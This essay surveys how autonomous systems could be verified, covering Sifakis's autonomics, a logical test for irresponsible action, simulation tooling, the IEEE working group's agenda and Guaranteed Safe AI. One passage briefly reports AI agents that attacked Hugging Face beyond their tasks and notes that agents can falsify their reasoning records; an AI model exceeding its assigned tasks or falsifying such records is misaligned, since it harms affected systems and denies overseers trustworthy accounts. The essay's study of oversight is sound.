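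His example of a factory delivery robot shows how the proactive module would work. The robot needs other machines and people to accept its deliveries as reliable. When a faulty sensor causes it to leave packages in the wrong places, those machines and people stop trusting it. The proactive module detects that this condition no longer holds and lists possible remedies: checking the sensors, making a series of test deliveries, or having a human confirm future deliveries. It then weighs time, energy and the urgency of the waiting packages, and passes the best option to the reactive module.

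Fisher and colleagues verified belief-desire-intention agents whose plans programmers had written beforehand. Sifakis wants agents to compute their plans as they work, so that they can adapt to situations that nobody foresaw. But such agents would lack the fixed set of plans that made the verified agents comparatively easy to check.

### Behavioural and cognitive properties

An accessible knowledge base would also let engineers examine why an agent acted. Sifakis calls a property behavioural if an observer can judge it from the system's inputs and outputs, such as whether it avoids collisions. A cognitive property also depends on what the agent knew and how it decided. For instance, if an agent claims that the Earth is flat, an observer must examine its knowledge to tell whether it is lying or ignorant.

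He writes the condition for acting irresponsibly as

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N)).

Here x is the agent, a is an action and N is the set of norms in the agent's knowledge base. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first half is true if the agent performs the action, and the second is true if the agent knows that the norms do not permit the action.

Suppose two factory vehicles drive onto a walkway that is closed to traffic while workers change shifts. The first has the rule in its knowledge base and recognises the walkway, but drives onto it anyway because it is late. The second was never given the rule. Their behaviour is identical, but only the first satisfies the formula. The first vehicle needs a change in how it weighs its goals, while the second needs the missing rule.

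The formula is more useful for diagnosis than for assurance. A vehicle with no norms can never satisfy it, so it can never act "irresponsibly" in this sense, however dangerous it is. Engineers would also have to show that the knowledge base contains the right norms and that the vehicle recognises when they apply. Fisher and colleagues faced the same problem with the belief that no obstacle is ahead.

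Sifakis argues that current AI systems do not provide the access to knowledge and reasoning that such checks need. The recorded reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is a partial counterexample, because it showed that they knew the attack was outside their tasks. But agents can falsify such records, so the records provide weaker access than a knowledge base that the system demonstrably uses.

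Sifakis writes that using an agent's explicit knowledge, as his design does, might compensate for the limits of testing, but that this is "merely a potential avenue, not a proven solution". Several necessary parts do not yet work well enough. An agent has to find the relevant facts in its memory, but language models translate ordinary questions into database queries with an accuracy generally below 90%. At 90% per query, an agent that needs ten queries will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Current AI planners also tend to produce a fixed sequence of steps, which is no use if other agents react after the first step. Sifakis thinks the hardest task for an agent is to recognise and fill gaps in its own knowledge.

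### Tools that exist and tools that do not

Progress has been more tangible in simulation. Sifakis and Harel describe a test system in which a simulator runs a model of the vehicles and their surroundings, a scenario generator steers the simulation towards situations worth testing, and a monitor checks each run against formal rules. The generator then uses the monitor's results to help choose the next scenario.

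Engineers can already assemble much of this for driving. The table compares the tools named in the autonomics papers with the gaps those papers describe.

| Part of the foundation | Available for driving | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Describing situations | OpenSCENARIO, a format for driving scenarios, and Scenic, a language that assigns probabilities to them | A shared vocabulary for different kinds of autonomous systems |
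| Stating rules | Formal versions of some traffic rules, and monitors generated from such rules | A way to specify how a system should balance conflicting goals |
| Simulating | CARLA and other driving simulators | Reports of what the tested system perceived, and detection of behaviour nobody specified |
| Choosing tests | Paracosm, which samples combinations of conditions systematically | A criterion for having tested enough |
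| Combining programs and networks | Solvers that prove some properties of networks | Guidance on which component should do what |

The tools in the first column mostly concern roads and do not form one system. Sifakis and Harel also point out a conflict between realism and analysis. Many industrial simulators use software written for games, which draws a convincing street, but a monitor needs a precise description of the street, such as which car is at which entrance to a roundabout. The monitor in their design checks only the rules it has been given, so it would not report a splashed pedestrian unless someone had written a rule about puddles.

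The most serious gap is the lack of a criterion for sufficient testing. Sifakis cites tests of four self-driving programs in which handling a difficult scenario did not guarantee handling an easier version of it. Testers therefore cannot save work by testing only the hardest scenarios, and in 2026 Sifakis still finds no adequate measure of test coverage for driverless cars.

### The IEEE working group's agenda

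Leahy and colleagues set out a research agenda for verification and leave validation aside. They first ask for requirements that capture reasonable conduct, including legal, ethical and social expectations, in a form engineers can verify. They want standard processes for working out what "reasonable" requires of a particular system, and do not propose a definition of the term.

The second concerns the links between levels of description. One of their examples is the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To verify it, engineers have to translate it into requirements for perception, decision and movement. For a delivery vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second, this might work as follows:

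1. The perception software needs three images to confirm a pedestrian, at ten images per second. The vehicle travels 0.6 metres in that time.
2. The planner takes 0.2 seconds to order a stop, which adds 0.4 metres.
3. The brakes slow the vehicle by 2 metres per second squared, so it needs another metre to stop.
4. Ten feet is about 3 metres, so the sensors must detect every pedestrian at a distance of at least 5 metres.

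Three teams could each verify their part of this chain. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as effective, the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop and ends up 2 metres from the pedestrian. The perception software and the planner still meet their requirements, and the brakes may too if their team tested them only on a dry floor. The error is in the translation from the original rule, which did not mention floors. Leahy and colleagues want research on how to show that such translations are correct and complete.

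Once a system has detected that its model no longer fits, the working group also wants it to work out how far the change has weakened the original verification. A vehicle on a wet floor could then warn its users that its stopping distance is no longer assured. More ambitiously, a system could run new simulations or tests and update its own verification. The underwater vehicle of Calinescu and colleagues already did this to a limited extent for sensor rates, using requirements and a model that people had fixed beforehand. The group acknowledges that if a system may also revise its model, someone has to verify the component that revises it.

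This agenda focuses more on whether evidence remains valid after deployment, and less on building the system, than autonomics does. Both depend on someone supplying a description of acceptable behaviour that is good enough to check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The British research agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

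Sifakis's planner, which looks for a safe region in a graph of states, is a small version of the same idea. The graph is the world model, the harmful states define the specification, and the search establishes that the planner's actions avoid them. Guaranteed Safe AI would extend this to systems and surroundings far too complex to graph by hand.

The value of the guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm on a mission to ε if the model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in some relevant way is δ. Then

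P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the total is about 1%. Halving δ, the doubt about the model, would roughly halve that total, but a proof that made ε a thousand times smaller would barely change it. The proof still lets assessors concentrate on checking the model, because they no longer have to worry about the system's choices within it.

### Can a world model be complete enough?

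Critics can object that no model includes everything. Leahy and colleagues say that unknown aspects of the environment are inherently impossible to model, so designers have to rely on their expectations of what could happen.

A defender can reply that a model does not have to be complete if it is cautious. Engineers could assume that anything may appear in the yard and move in any direction, up to a certain speed, instead of listing every kind of object. The delivery vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react and 1 second to brake, and travels 2 metres in that time. If nothing in the yard moves faster than walking pace, 1.5 metres per second, an object can approach by up to 2.25 metres before the vehicle stops. A vehicle that always begins to stop when an object comes within 4.25 metres will therefore be stationary before any contact. This holds even for a new kind of robot or an escaped goat, provided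 that the vehicle detects it at that distance and it moves no faster than walking pace.

But caution can make the vehicle less useful. If electric scooters can cross the yard at 7 metres per second, the distance grows to 12.5 metres, and the vehicle would hardly ever move in narrow aisles. The engineers could slow the vehicle, ban scooters, or accept a weaker guarantee. The cautious model also does not cover weak floors or falling loads. It can cover unfamiliar objects that pose a known kind of danger, which is an improvement on a list of objects, but engineers must still identify the kinds of danger.

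### Can anyone specify reasonable conduct?

A second objection is that reasonable conduct depends on too many details to write down. Harel and colleagues observe that courts often debate at length whether a single human decision was reasonable. Engineers would have to settle such questions in advance for many situations.

However, a specification can be useful even if it leaves some questions open. Researchers have formalized the rules for highways and for junctions without signals. Developers can also forbid acts that almost nobody would defend, such as driving on after a collision without checking whether someone is under the car. That rule doesn't require a theory of reasonableness, and it would have forbidden the worst part of the Cruise crash.

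For broader cases, Marron and colleagues suggest that developers imagine drafting a legal contract about the system's behaviour, with terms wide enough to cover situations nobody has listed. People can work with a phrase such as "take due care" because they share a sense of what it means and a court can settle disputes later. A vehicle has to apply the phrase within a fraction of a second, so its developers still need to translate it into something the vehicle can detect. A partial specification therefore gives good reason to expect that a system will avoid certain acts, but much weaker reason to expect that it will act sensibly when no rule applies.

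### Managing without a new theory

The strongest practical challenge to these foundations is that insurance, liability or limits on autonomy may be enough without any of them, as Harel and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. No general theory of autonomy exists, yet Waymo has expanded with ordinary testing, insurance and regulators who can suspend its permits.

Insurance works well when losses are frequent enough to estimate and do not all occur together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vehicles, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious crash in a year. It can expect about 10 crashes a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the vehicles instead share a software fault that has a 1% chance each year of making them all crash, the average is still 10, but the insurer will usually pay nothing and may one day have to pay for 1,000. Past claims would not reveal this risk until that day. Insurers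 would therefore have good reason to ask for evidence about shared faults, the kind of evidence a foundation is supposed to supply.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful because a court can make the manufacturer pay for harm. It does not require the machine to feel punishment, a capacity that Sifakis regards as a basic difference between people and machines. But compensation comes after the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company remove a fault it does not know about. Marron and colleagues also argue that the risks may exceed what society can manage through insurance and regulation.

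Limiting autonomy has support within the autonomics programme. Sifakis and Harel doubt that rigorous methods will ever give the same confidence in autonomous systems as in airliners, whose failure rate they put at 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. Unless new methods emerge, they advise limiting ambitions for total autonomy and dividing the work between people and machines. But they consider it very risky to have a person supervise an autopilot and take over on request, because that person needs enough information and time to understand the situation. The operator in Tempe received no useful warning and was not watching the road.

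Restricting where the system works avoids that problem. A factory owner can ban scooters, keep the floor dry, install cameras above the aisles and let the vehicle stop whenever it is uncertain. Existing methods may be enough under those restrictions. But a taxi company cannot control city streets in the same way, and rescue robots are meant for buildings that nobody has been able to prepare.
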